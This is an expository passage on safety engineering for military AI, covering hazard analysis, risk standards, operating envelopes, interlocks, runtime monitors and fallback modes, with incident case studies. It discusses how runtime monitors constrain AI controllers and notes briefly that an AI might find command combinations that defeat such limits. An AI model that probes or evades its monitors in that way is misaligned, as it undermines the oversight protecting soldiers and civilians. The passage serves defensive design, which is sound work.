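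The US Missile Defense Agency used a version of STPA to assess its ballistic missile defences. Pereira and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional interceptor whose operators choose when the software should drop old radar tracks. If an operator switches off every option, old tracks stay active indefinitely. Entering the "weapons free" command by mistake would then enable live firing even with no threat in the sky and no failed component.

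Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Both are leading proponents of the method, and for evidence they refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops. Finding more causes also does not necessarily prevent more accidents. The work may grow quickly too. With ten commands, four ways for each to go wrong and six yes-or-no conditions such as "friendly drone in range", analysts have 10 × 4 × 64 = 2,560 combinations to consider, though they can dismiss many at a glance.

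The analysis can only be as complete as the diagram the analysts drew. Pereira and colleagues count it as an advantage that the analysis is complete once the analysts have examined every command, but in the Texas laser incident, a diagram that left out the border agency would have left out the reported cause.

The 2003 Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado shows why a project may need both approaches. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) reports that the Patriot had mistaken the aircraft for a radar-homing missile and received no reply to its identification signal. British investigators presumed that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault. A failure-mode table would have listed that fault, but it probably would not have led analysts to ask why a friendly aircraft coming in to land fitted the software's description of a missile.

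Failure-mode tables and fault trees are the better choice for the gun's motors, wiring and receiver, because manufacturers know how often such parts fail and the project needs those numbers. STPA suits the software, the operator and the links between them. It can start before anyone has chosen the parts, but it does not produce probabilities. If a project has time for only one method early on, STPA is probably the better choice for an AI system, since most of what is new in such a system is the software and the way people use it.

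### Causes that learning adds

Both methods need a list of reasons the classifier might give a wrong label, and that list is different for a trained network than for hand-written code.

The most familiar reason is that the scene differs from the training pictures, as with the drone with a pod or the first snow of winter. The training data may also be biased or out of date. If nearly all the pictures of hostile drones show one model, the classifier may learn to recognise that model and miss the enemy's next one. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, traced how bad training data in a ship's self-defence system could lead it to miss an attack or fire on something harmless. They also counted operators' distrust as a risk, since a correct warning is useless if the crew ignores it.

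A network can also give a wrong label a high percentage. The classifier gives each label a score s, and a standard formula converts the scores to percentages by dividing e^s for each label by the sum of e^s over all labels. Scores of 6 for hostile, 2 for friendly and 1 for unknown become 98 percent hostile. The percentages must add up to 100 even when the object resembles nothing in the training pictures, so a high percentage means only that one label scored well above the others. Including an "unknown" label doesn't reliably prevent this error, because the network learned that label from examples too.

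Language models can invent facts. Suppose one summarises the day's flight plans for the commander and writes that no friendly flights are due after dark, although this appears in no document. The commander then relaxes the gun's firing rules. In STPA's terms, the commander is a controller who has given a bad command because of false information. The matching constraint in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) is that the system must not produce faulty information, or must warn the user when it does. The check that enforces this constraint can also suppress correct answers, including a real flight plan.

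Engineers are still adapting the method to such systems. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets its steps for networks that learn to control machines by trial and error, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to frontier models.

### Ranking the hazards

Analysts rank the hazards they find because no project can work on all of them at once. American military projects use the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). The current edition includes a first set of changes, dated 27 September 2023 and listed in GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). DeLuca and Vega's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024) explains that these changes added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for projects to include requirements for reducing it. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that a working group had found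 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024 and that a new edition, 882F, may follow. The U.S. Air Force's local safety rules of 1 May, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still use the 2023 edition.

The standard sorts the possible results of a hazard by severity. "Catastrophic" includes any death or a loss of at least $10 million, and "marginal" includes an injury that causes someone to miss a day of work or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million. "Critical" lies between them, and "negligible" is the lowest category. Severity depends on what could happen. The wreck that injured two mechanics could have hit the fuel truck, so the hazard could be catastrophic even though those injuries were not.

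Probability runs from "frequent" through "probable", "occasional" and "remote" to "improbable", which usually means less than one in a million. A matrix combines severity and probability into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. The table below applies the matrix to H1, using the probabilities from the fault tree. It assumes the gun serves for 20 years, a drone costs $200,000, and one falling wreck in ten kills somebody.

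| Result | Severity | Without tags, over 20 years | With tags, over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base loses a drone | Marginal | 73 times: frequent, serious risk | 0.7 times: occasional, medium risk |
| A wreck kills someone | Catastrophic | 7 times: probable, high risk | 0.07 times: remote, serious risk |

The tags prevent 99 percent of these accidents, yet each risk falls by only one level. The matrix helps a project decide what to work on first, but it is too coarse to compare two good safeguards.

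The standard also ranks remedies. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by changing the design to reduce it, adding safety devices, adding warnings and, last, training and procedures. A metal stop that keeps a gun barrel from pointing at a village therefore ranks above a warning light, which ranks above telling the operator to be careful.

### Why software needs another scale

The table depends on the assumption that the classifier mislabels one friendly drone in 1,000. Engineers can estimate a motor's failure rate by watching many motors wear out. But the Department of Defense concedes in its standard that the chance of a single software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be estimated from historical data.

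The error rate of a learned component also depends on the inputs it receives. Say a classifier misidentifies 0.1 percent of friendly drones without pods and 50 percent of those with them. If no drone carries a pod, the error rate is 0.1 percent. If one flight in ten carries one, the rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 50, or about 5.1 percent. That is 51 times as high, with no change to the software. Retraining changes the rate again, and an enemy may also change it in wartime. More testing reduces uncertainty about the rate only for conditions like those in the test.

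For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with how much control the software has over dangerous equipment. In category 1 nobody can step in before harm occurs, while in category 2 an independent safeguard has time to act. Whether five seconds is enough time for the gun's operator is debatable, but both categories require the strictest level of work where a death is possible. At that level, the project must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests.

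If the gun waits for the operator to approve each shot and has independent backups, it falls into category 3, and the project no longer has to analyse the code. A decision-support system that only supplies information could fall into category 4, which does not require analysis of the design either. The project has to do less analysis as responsibility passes to a person, whether or not that person can recognise a bad recommendation. This is a weakness when software recommends thousands of targets a day.

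Even the strictest level is poorly suited to a neural network, because analysts can learn little from the classifier's code about which drones it will mislabel. The other tasks still help, especially if the requirements analysis covers the training images.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that nobody has shown that military AI meets even basic safety engineering standards. It reasons that engineers must state what a system is for, where it will operate and how often it may fail before they can judge whether it is safe enough. A general-purpose model comes with no such statement, and the usual tests of such models have little to do with weapons. Company secrecy and military classification keep outsiders from checking, and the military versions are hard to separate from commercial models whose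 training data nobody outside the company has seen. AI Now wants a moratorium on military uses of AI until there is rigorous evidence of safety.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that AI companies have started to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision that should belong to legislatures and other public bodies. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon's four commercial models would probably not meet the usual defence thresholds for critical uses.

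In a statement quoted by Fudan University, the Department of Defense defends such models by saying that they help staff combine data, understand a situation and make decisions. AI Now could accept that the models are useful without giving up its argument. OpenAI points to filters, monitoring, logs and human review, according to the trade site AI CERTs, which also reports that government testers found weaknesses and the company fixed them within days. These measures help against forbidden requests but offer less protection when an officer asks a permitted question and the model invents an answer.

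The best reply comes from Jin and Kapusta (2025), who propose that each military AI project state its claims about a system and collect evidence for them, quickly enough not to delay useful systems. They accept AI Now's standard and dispute only that meeting it must take long. But having such a process does not show that any particular model meets the standard.

AI Now has shown that public evidence of safety is missing, not that the systems are unsafe. But in safety engineering the builder has to show that a system is safe, so the missing evidence should count against using a model that helps choose targets. The moratorium goes further than this argument supports, because if safety depends on the particular use, as AI Now itself says, a model that summarises travel rules needs very little evidence. Even good evidence may not stay valid, because general-purpose models do many tasks and keep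 changing. War on the Rocks notes that this makes it inadequate to test a system once and then use it indefinitely.

### How an analysis goes wrong

An analysis can follow every step and still miss the main danger, often because someone copied it from an analysis of another system. Suppose the contractor adapts the gun from one that defends ships and reuses its list of hazards. There was no village behind the target at sea, so the list omits H2, and so does every later step. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. An old list of hazards is a good starting point if someone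 checks what has changed for each entry and then looks for hazards that the old system could not have had.

Letting an AI write the first draft is a newer risk. It is tempting when there are 2,560 combinations to check, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models for the repetitive parts. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) warns that a draft narrows the engineer's own search. Engineers tend to check what the draft contains instead of looking for what it omits, and they doubt a hazard that the AI did not mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the rest. Siddique estimates that checking the draft takes 60 to 70 percent of the effort, but nobody has measured this. There is better evidence that drafts need checking, since experts in an earlier study that Siddique cites had to correct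 about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 listed for an STPA.

Suppose a system has 100 hazardous scenarios, of which an engineer working alone would find 70 and an AI 60. If they work separately, and what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses, both will miss 12 scenarios (30% of 40%), so together they find 88. If the engineer instead starts from the AI's draft and, anchored by it, notices only 10 of the 40 scenarios it lacks, the total is 70, the same as the engineer would find alone. Any stronger anchoring would bring the total below 70, so using the AI would make the analysis worse.

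To counter anchoring, Siddique proposes that the engineer finish an analysis before seeing the AI's, and then either merge the two or ask the AI what is missing. This gives up some of the time the AI saves. Newer models probably write better drafts than ChatGPT-4 did, and a draft with 95 of the 100 scenarios would leave much less for an anchored engineer to miss. But on a real project nobody knows the total number of scenarios, so nobody can tell whether a draft contains 95 percent of them or 60 percent.

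## Setting operating limits and a safe fallback

Engineers can use a list of hazards to see what to avoid, but they cannot build or test a gun against a description like "people in its line of fire". No sensor on the base-defence gun can find everyone in the village. Engineers therefore have to turn each hazard into a requirement with a numerical limit, a way to measure whether the gun is within that limit, and an action for when the gun reaches it. For the village, the requirement might be that the firing circuit has no power whenever the barrel points between compass bearings of 200 and 260 degrees, which a tester can check in an afternoon with a compass and a voltmeter.

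Turning hazards into numerical limits leaves some dangers out. The forbidden arc protects the houses, but not a farmer who walks home along the other side of the fence. Reviewers need to keep comparing the numbers with the original hazards, because a gun can meet every requirement and still be dangerous in a way the numbers don't cover.

### The operating envelope

Many of these numbers describe the gun's *operating envelope*, the conditions for which its engineers designed and tested it. When the gun leaves its envelope, it should switch to a *fallback*, a simpler and safer behaviour. An envelope for the gun might look like this:

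| Condition | Limit | How the gun can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Targets within 600 metres and outside the arc over the village | Radar, and an angle sensor on the mount |
| Duration | 12 hours since the last restart and sensor check | A clock |
| Targets | Objects less than three metres across, flying at 10 to 60 metres a second | Radar and camera |
| Weather | Visibility of at least 1,500 metres | A visibility meter |
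| Data quality | Readings less than 0.2 seconds old, with radar and camera placing the object within 10 metres of each other | A comparison in software |

Projects are most likely to neglect the last column. The Army's 1991 warning to Patriot crews about "very long run times" was too vague for a clock to enforce. Other limits are hard to measure. The gun's trials covered only unmodified drones, so strictly its envelope excludes any drone with an added sensor pod, but no instrument measures how closely an object resembles the training pictures.

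The operating limits for decision-support software include which questions it may be used to answer. CSET advises militaries to use AI for narrow questions that suit it and to leave others, such as what an enemy intends, to human judgment. For instance, a program might count the aircraft on an enemy runway but not predict whether they are about to attack. CSET also recommends mission-specific requirements, including measures of the software's confidence.

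A narrow envelope makes accidents less likely, but it also makes the gun less useful. If the gun stops working whenever visibility drops below 1,500 metres, an enemy who learns this will attack in fog. Engineers can report how well the gun has performed in fog, but the commander has to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

### Limits the AI cannot override

If the same program aims the gun and enforces all its limits, one fault can make both functions fail. Designers therefore use *interlocks* to enforce the most important limits. These are devices that make an action impossible unless some condition holds. For example, a switch on the gun's mount can cut power to the firing circuit whenever the barrel enters the forbidden arc. The switch has to sense where the barrel actually points. If it relied on the angle that the AI had ordered, the circuit could stay powered when a jammed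 motor had left the barrel pointing over the village.

Timers and ammunition limits work even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. If the gun fires 20 rounds a second and its feed mechanism locks after 40 until the operator releases it, no burst can last more than two seconds. The lock would not have saved the base's own drone, but it limits how many shells fly on towards whatever is behind the target. A timer can cancel the gun's permission to fire at the end of each shift. The Department of Defense's directive also requires autonomous weapons to stay within limits on time and area.

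An interlock gives little protection if it is easy to switch off. In June 2025, support vessels were towing self-driving boats out of a Californian harbour for a military test. A software lock was supposed to keep the boats' autonomy mode off until they were far out at sea. An operator on the dock accidentally disabled the lock on one boat by sending it a message, according to Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), which reprints the account in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

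In autonomy mode, the boat had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, including the vessel towing it. It accelerated with the tow rope still attached, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, whose captain had no way to take control. It then turned back towards the captain in the water. Another captain steered a vessel between them, and a third towboat pulled the man out without serious injury.

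The 80-metre rule was itself a safeguard, meant to prevent collisions in open water, but it did not make sense for a boat under tow. Afterwards the programme added a physical button that blocks such accidental commands. The button is better than the lock because a mistaken message cannot operate it. The programme also made the boats display their current mode prominently.

### How a runtime monitor works

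An interlock checks one yes-or-no condition. A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that checks the AI's outputs during use and can trigger the fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a primary controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, proposes a command. The monitor checks the command and the machine's state, and lets the command through if it is safe. Otherwise, a simple backup controller changes or replaces it.

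The difficult part is deciding what counts as safe, because a machine can be within its limits and already be certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, but no driver could stop it in time. The monitor must therefore check whether the backup would still work if it took over a moment later. For a vehicle at distance d from a wall, with a maximum braking rate a, the highest safe speed is the square root of 2ad.

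The same formula applies to a turning gun barrel. Suppose the barrel swings towards the village at 100 degrees a second and its motors can slow it by 400 degrees a second every second. It needs 100² ÷ (2 × 400), or 12.5 degrees, to stop. If the monitor takes 0.05 seconds to react, the barrel moves another five degrees, so the monitor has to start braking it 17.5 degrees before the forbidden arc. When the barrel turns at only 20 degrees a second, 1.5 degrees is enough. A fixed margin would have to be 17.5 degrees at every speed, which would keep the gun out of some sky that it could safely cover.

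The monitor can be a short program with a few formulas, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than they could a neural network. They also do not have to repeat that work each time they retrain the network, because the monitor applies the same checks to every proposal, whatever produced it. This is a large advantage for software that changes every month. Still, Hobbs and colleagues do not think a monitor removes the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

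One reason for their caution is that a monitor can enforce only what it can measure. It can keep a barrel from pointing at a village because an angle sensor measures the barrel's direction. It cannot enforce "never shoot at a friendly drone", because it would have to recognise friendly drones, which is the problem the neural network was supposed to solve. It can only check for evidence of whether a drone is friendly, such as a radio tag or a flight path that matches the day's schedule. Monitors therefore protect much better against shells landing in the wrong place than against the gun choosing the wrong target.

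Designers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor *latched* if the backup stays in charge until a stated condition is met, and *unlatched* if the primary controller resumes as soon as the system is safe again. The gun's stop button would be latched if it blocked fire on an object until the operator lifted the block, instead of lapsing after ten seconds.

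### The record of ground-collision avoidance

The best-known monitor of this kind in military service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), checks human pilots. It takes over when a pilot is about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. Fighter pilots sometimes do this because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. Such crashes account for 75 percent of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

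The system relies on GPS and a digital terrain map and continually predicts the aircraft's path, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Air Force Reserve Command says that when the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet (about 5,200 metres) to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student three times to recover. Around the third call, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

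Counts of such rescues differ. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* lists 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Counting a rescue means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easier to accept for an unconscious student than for a pilot who was late to pull up. The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. That is the developer's own estimate, and confirming it would require a count of the crashes that happened anyway as well as the rescues.

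Even so, the evidence for this system is much better than for most safeguards in military software. Pilots at first resisted it because they feared losing control of the aircraft and getting needless warnings, according to the Service to America Medals, an awards programme for American civil servants. The first rescue came a few weeks after installation and changed many minds. The system also waits until the last instant to act, so it rarely interrupts a low pass that the pilot intended.

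The gun's designers cannot expect the same success. The ground does not move, and surveyors can map it years in advance. Pulling up is nearly always the right response to an imminent crash, whereas the gun has no action that is always safe. Auto GCAS also took nearly three decades to develop, even though avoiding the ground is a simpler problem than telling one drone from another.

Newer monitors try to interfere less. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flights of one such system, Guardrails, on a modified F-16. The software gradually takes over from the pilot by mixing the pilot's command with a safe manoeuvre. The mix is set by a number that rises as the aircraft nears a limit, from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the safe manoeuvre completely replaces the pilot's command.

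Over five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to break four limits: a boundary on the map, a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and a maximum of four times the force of gravity (4 g). Guardrails passed all 14 tests. The aircraft still exceeded the force limit by fractions of a g, because the software restricted the command and the aircraft's controls responded less precisely than the simplified model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot and the software gave opposing commands.

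The researchers say that an extra margin would remove the small violations, and the same remedy would suit the gun's forbidden arc. The overshoot also shows that a mathematical guarantee about the model applies to the real machine only as far as the two behave alike. Guardrails supervised a human in these flights, although the researchers designed it for AI pilots too. A person trying to break the limits is a fairly hard test, but an AI might find combinations of commands that no pilot would attempt. Mixing would not work for the gun's trigger, because there is nothing between firing and holding fire.

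### Noticing unfamiliar objects

A monitor can read visibility from a meter, but it needs another method to detect objects unlike any in the training images. The classifier's confidence score is a poor guide because it can be 98 percent even for such an object.

A common alternative uses the long list of numbers that the network computes from each picture before it chooses a label. Pictures in which the network detects similar features get similar lists. Engineers store the lists for the training pictures. For each new picture, a detector measures the distance from the picture's list to the nearest stored lists and flags the object as unfamiliar if that distance exceeds a limit. Engineers can also train several networks separately and flag any object on which they disagree.

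Both methods make errors. Suppose that, at the limit the engineers choose, the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar objects and catches 80 percent of unfamiliar ones. If ten of 1,000 objects are unfamiliar, it would flag about 58 objects, of which only eight would be unfamiliar, and it would miss the other two unfamiliar objects. A lower limit on the distance would catch more unfamiliar objects but send the gun into its fallback more often.

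The detector may also fail on the objects that matter most. The network learned to distinguish hostile drones from friendly ones, but not familiar drones from new ones. If the sensor pod makes a friendly drone look like a hostile model, the drone's list of numbers will be close to those of real hostile drones, and the detector won't flag it. The same resemblance then causes both the wrong label and the failure to catch it. A check that uses other information, such as the radio tag or the flight schedule, is less exposed to this problem.

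A good test score is also weak evidence of how a detector will perform in war, because testers can measure it only on unfamiliar objects they thought to collect, and the enemy will bring others. Recent work on military AI treats the problem as unsolved. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) lists testing AI against battlefield conditions absent from its training among the steps the US military still has to take. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) points out that civilian developers did not design their methods for jamming and deception. It proposes setting up adversarial testing by 2027, an open benchmark for robustness between 2027 and 2029, and trials under realistic operational conditions by 2030. On that timetable, a contractor who quotes a detection rate today can offer little evidence that it would hold in combat.

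Detecting unfamiliar objects is therefore useful as one signal among several, but letting the gun fire at everything the detector fails to flag would be unwise.

### Choosing when to fire

Even for familiar objects, the classifier produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the gun treats an object as hostile. This threshold is hard to set because hostile drones are rare.

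Suppose the gun tracks 10,000 objects over several months, mostly birds and friendly drones, and ten are hostile. The classifier catches 99 percent of hostile objects and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. On average, it raises 9.9 correct alarms (99 percent of 10) and 99.9 false ones (1 percent of 9,990), so an alarm has about a 9 percent chance of being correct. In general, if a share p of objects is hostile, and the classifier catches a share c of these and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the chance that an alarm is correct is cp ÷ (cp + f(1 − p)).

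Engineers can raise the threshold or require a second sensor to agree. The table shows the results of each option for the same 10,000 objects. The figures for the stricter thresholds are invented but follow a typical pattern, and the second sensor is as accurate as the first.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Hostile objects caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
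| Original threshold | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Stricter (catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 9.0 | 10.0 | 47% |
| Very strict (catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 7.0 | 1.0 | 88% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 9.8 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Two sensors agree, but a tenth of the first one's false alarms also fool the second | 9.8 | 10.9 | 47% |

The very strict threshold removes nearly all the false alarms but lets three hostile drones through. A second sensor removes about as many false alarms and misses almost no hostile drones, provided the two sensors err independently. The last row shows that if even one false alarm in ten has a cause that makes both sensors err, such as a pod that changes a drone's shape on radar and on camera, there are 11 times as many false alarms as with independent sensors. Two cameras trained on the same pictures would probably do worse still. A radar and a camera are a better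 pair, and a radio tag is better again because it does not depend on the drone's appearance.

A second sensor adds expense, and if the gun needs both sensors to agree, it cannot fire when fog blinds the camera. Designers could let either sensor raise the alarm on its own, but false alarms would then roughly double, to about 199.

Whether a 47 percent chance justifies firing depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a hostile object does M units of harm and shooting at a harmless one does F, firing does less harm on average than holding fire when the chance that the object is hostile exceeds F ÷ (F + M). If a hostile drone that gets through does four times as much harm as a mistaken shot, the gun should fire only when that chance is above 20 percent. After an alarm, the chance is well below 20 percent at the original threshold and above it at the stricter one.

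If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects are hostile, as in a raid, the original threshold gives 990 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 92 percent of alarms are real. Using the same setting is reckless on a quiet evening but reasonable under heavy attack, so no contractor can choose the right threshold once, at the factory. Letting the gun adjust its own threshold is risky too, because the software would classify a run of false alarms as a raid. Having a commander select one of a few tested settings at the start of a shift is probably a better compromise.

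### Choosing a fallback

When a limit, a monitor or a detector takes the AI out of control, the system has to do something else. The main options are these:

| Fallback | What it needs | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A place where standing still is safe | The machine blocks others, or the enemy captures it |
| Hold fire | Some other defence | A hostile drone gets through |
| Return to base | Working navigation and a clear route | Friendly guns may mistake it for an intruder |
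| Hand over to a person | A working link and enough time | The person has seconds to understand the situation |
| Continue in a simpler mode | Rules that engineers have tested separately | The rules are cruder than the AI |

Stopping is often the first choice of fallback, since a machine at rest seems harmless. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles and helicopters can come to rest in a safe location, while ordinary aircraft have to circle. A safe location can be hard to find at sea.

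In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that ran on Lattice, software from the American company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused the company's representatives of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration and checked it at once. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Shelby Holliday and colleagues reported the incident in The Wall Street Journal in November 2025, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces part of their article.

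Some of the 30 boats may not have stopped. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that "over a dozen" idled, so 30 may be the number launched. Anduril replied in a blog post that "we do fail … a lot" and that the reported failures were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that the company attributed the towing of "several" vessels to a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed. Anduril argued that large exercises are the right place to find such faults because they bring together systems built on different assumptions.

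Anduril is right that it is better to discover this software fault in a test than in a battle. But finding the fault does not settle whether idling was a sensible response to it. A boat that receives commands it cannot accept needs some default response, and idling is better than moving without a valid command. When many boats idled at once during the exercise, though, they created a new hazard, and the only remedy was to tow them through the night.

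Two months later, such a hazard led to a collision in another Navy test off California. Reuters reported that one company's drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, a rival company's boat hit its side and leapt over its deck. A boat that stops therefore needs to alert others with lights and a radio signal that do not depend on the failed software, and the other boats need to be able to avoid it.

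A machine that stops near an enemy may be captured. In September 2026 Iran announced that it had captured an American underwater drone near the Strait of Hormuz. A US military spokesman said the drone had malfunctioned and lain there for more than a day, but that it carried no classified sonar or radar and had collected no sensitive data (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'*). The drone had broken down rather than entered a planned fallback, but one that stopped on purpose in the same waters would have been just as easy to pick up.

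A system cannot hand over to a person when its radio link fails. Daniels advises American forces to assume that most future operations will have poor communications or none. Designers therefore have to decide before a mission what the system will do if the link drops. A surveillance drone can fly home. An armed drone might continue only to a target that a person has already chosen, and lose its permission to attack after a set number of minutes without contact, in case the situation has changed since the order was given.

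The enemy can exploit that decision too. If a weapon holds fire when it loses its link, the enemy will jam the link just before attacking to disable it. If losing the link gives the weapon more freedom, the enemy can use jamming to cause accidents. The base can avoid much of this problem by connecting the operator to the gun with a buried cable. A drone far from home can't use a cable, so its designers have to decide which failure is worse. For a drone that attacks vehicles on a road that civilians also use, failing to attack is usually the lesser harm.

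Continuing in a simpler mode is often the best fallback for a defensive weapon, because it keeps some protection. Sofia and colleagues call this aim graceful degradation, where monitoring during use lets a system lose abilities step by step rather than all at once. Which abilities the gun loses could depend on what has failed. If fog blocks the camera's view, the gun can use a hand-written rule and fire only at untagged objects that fly straight at the base faster than 30 metres a second. That rule is predictable, but it will miss slow drones.

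If the tag receiver fails as well, the rule could select friendly drones on their way home, so the gun should wait for the operator to approve each shot. If the radar fails too, the operator has nothing useful to approve, so the gun should hold fire, raise its barrel away from the village and sound a siren. Without the siren, the mechanics beside the fuel truck would keep working in the open, believing the gun still protected them.

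## Stopping errors from building up within one task

The gun's software makes one decision about each drone, and a monitor can check that decision before the gun fires. An AI agent that helps prepare an air strike works through many steps, which may include translating and summarising reports, searching databases, nominating a target and drafting the plan. An early mistake can compound, as one did when the gun's tracking software swapped two drones' identities.

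### How a guess becomes a confirmed target

Suppose the base wants to find where the enemy stores its drones. In March an informant saw a covered lorry at a disused cement works and thought it might be carrying drones, but it was carrying furniture for families who had moved in. The table shows what happens to the informant's guess as the agent works.

| Step | Text after this step | What changed |
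|---|---|---|
| Informant's report | "Covered lorry at cement works in March, possibly carrying drones" | |
| Summary | "Drones reported at cement works" | "Possibly" and the date have gone |
| Database entry | "Cement works: drone storage site" | One sighting has become a permanent use |
| Target nomination | "Drone storage site, two sources" | The agent counted the summary and the database entry separately |
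| Strike plan | "Military site, no civilians expected" | The agent inferred this from the label |
| Briefing | "Confirmed drone storage site, low risk to civilians" | No trace of doubt is left |

Every summary leaves words out, so no single step looks like a mistake. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) point out in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* that fluent, confident text can also make a flawed conclusion look correct.

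Giving each judgement a probability would have preserved the doubt. Say there was a 60 percent chance that the lorry carried drones, a 70 percent chance that it unloaded them there, and a 60 percent chance that they are still there. Each statement is more likely true than false, but the chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 25 percent.

Analysts made this mistake long before they had AI. In its 2004 report on Iraq, excerpted by OnTheIssues, the US Senate Intelligence Committee found that analysts had built assessments on earlier judgments without carrying the uncertainties forward, which it called "layering".

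In May 1999 a similar chain of errors led American aircraft to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA's director described it to Congress in Tenet (1999), *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*. An officer knew the street address of a Yugoslav military supply agency's headquarters and estimated its position with a map-reading method too imprecise for bombing. The officer picked out the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters. The CIA reviewed the target in three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had located it, so the location "took on the mantle of fact".

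The target package contained no warning, so military reviewers assumed the location was accurate. They compared its coordinates with what an analyst had entered in a database, a check that Tenet called circular. The databases still placed the embassy at its old address, four miles away. Another officer remembered that the headquarters was a block from the chosen building and phoned the task force three days before the attack, but nobody senior enough to stop the attack heard about the doubt.

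A US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 may be a newer case. HuffPost Greece, citing CNN, reported that the military had ignored warnings about old database entries (Sgourdou, 2026). According to Bloomberg, an unreleased Pentagon review found that outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, which killed at least 123 children. Erfan (2026) relays Bloomberg's account, but the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates the findings. Members of Congress had demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Without the review itself, outsiders cannot tell how much of the old information was passed on by software rather than staff.

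### The arithmetic of long tasks

An agent that gets each step right with probability p gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t. At 99 percent per step, the chance of 100 correct steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to show that an agent can complete a task of ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps with success rate s. For a 50 percent success rate, that is 69 steps at 99 percent reliability per step and 693 at 99.9 percent, so a small improvement per step makes much longer tasks possible.

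Now suppose the agent's work is checked after every ten steps. A ten-step segment is correct with probability 0.99^10, or 90.4 percent, and faulty with probability 9.6 percent. If the check catches 90 percent of faulty segments and the agent redoes those until they pass, about 1 percent of attempts are faulty but pass anyway. The share of passing segments that are correct is then 0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.0096), or just under 99 percent, and all ten segments of the task are correct about 90 percent of the time. If the check catches only 30 percent of faulty segments, the share of passing segments that are correct is 0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.067), or 93 percent, and the whole task succeeds about 49 percent of the time.

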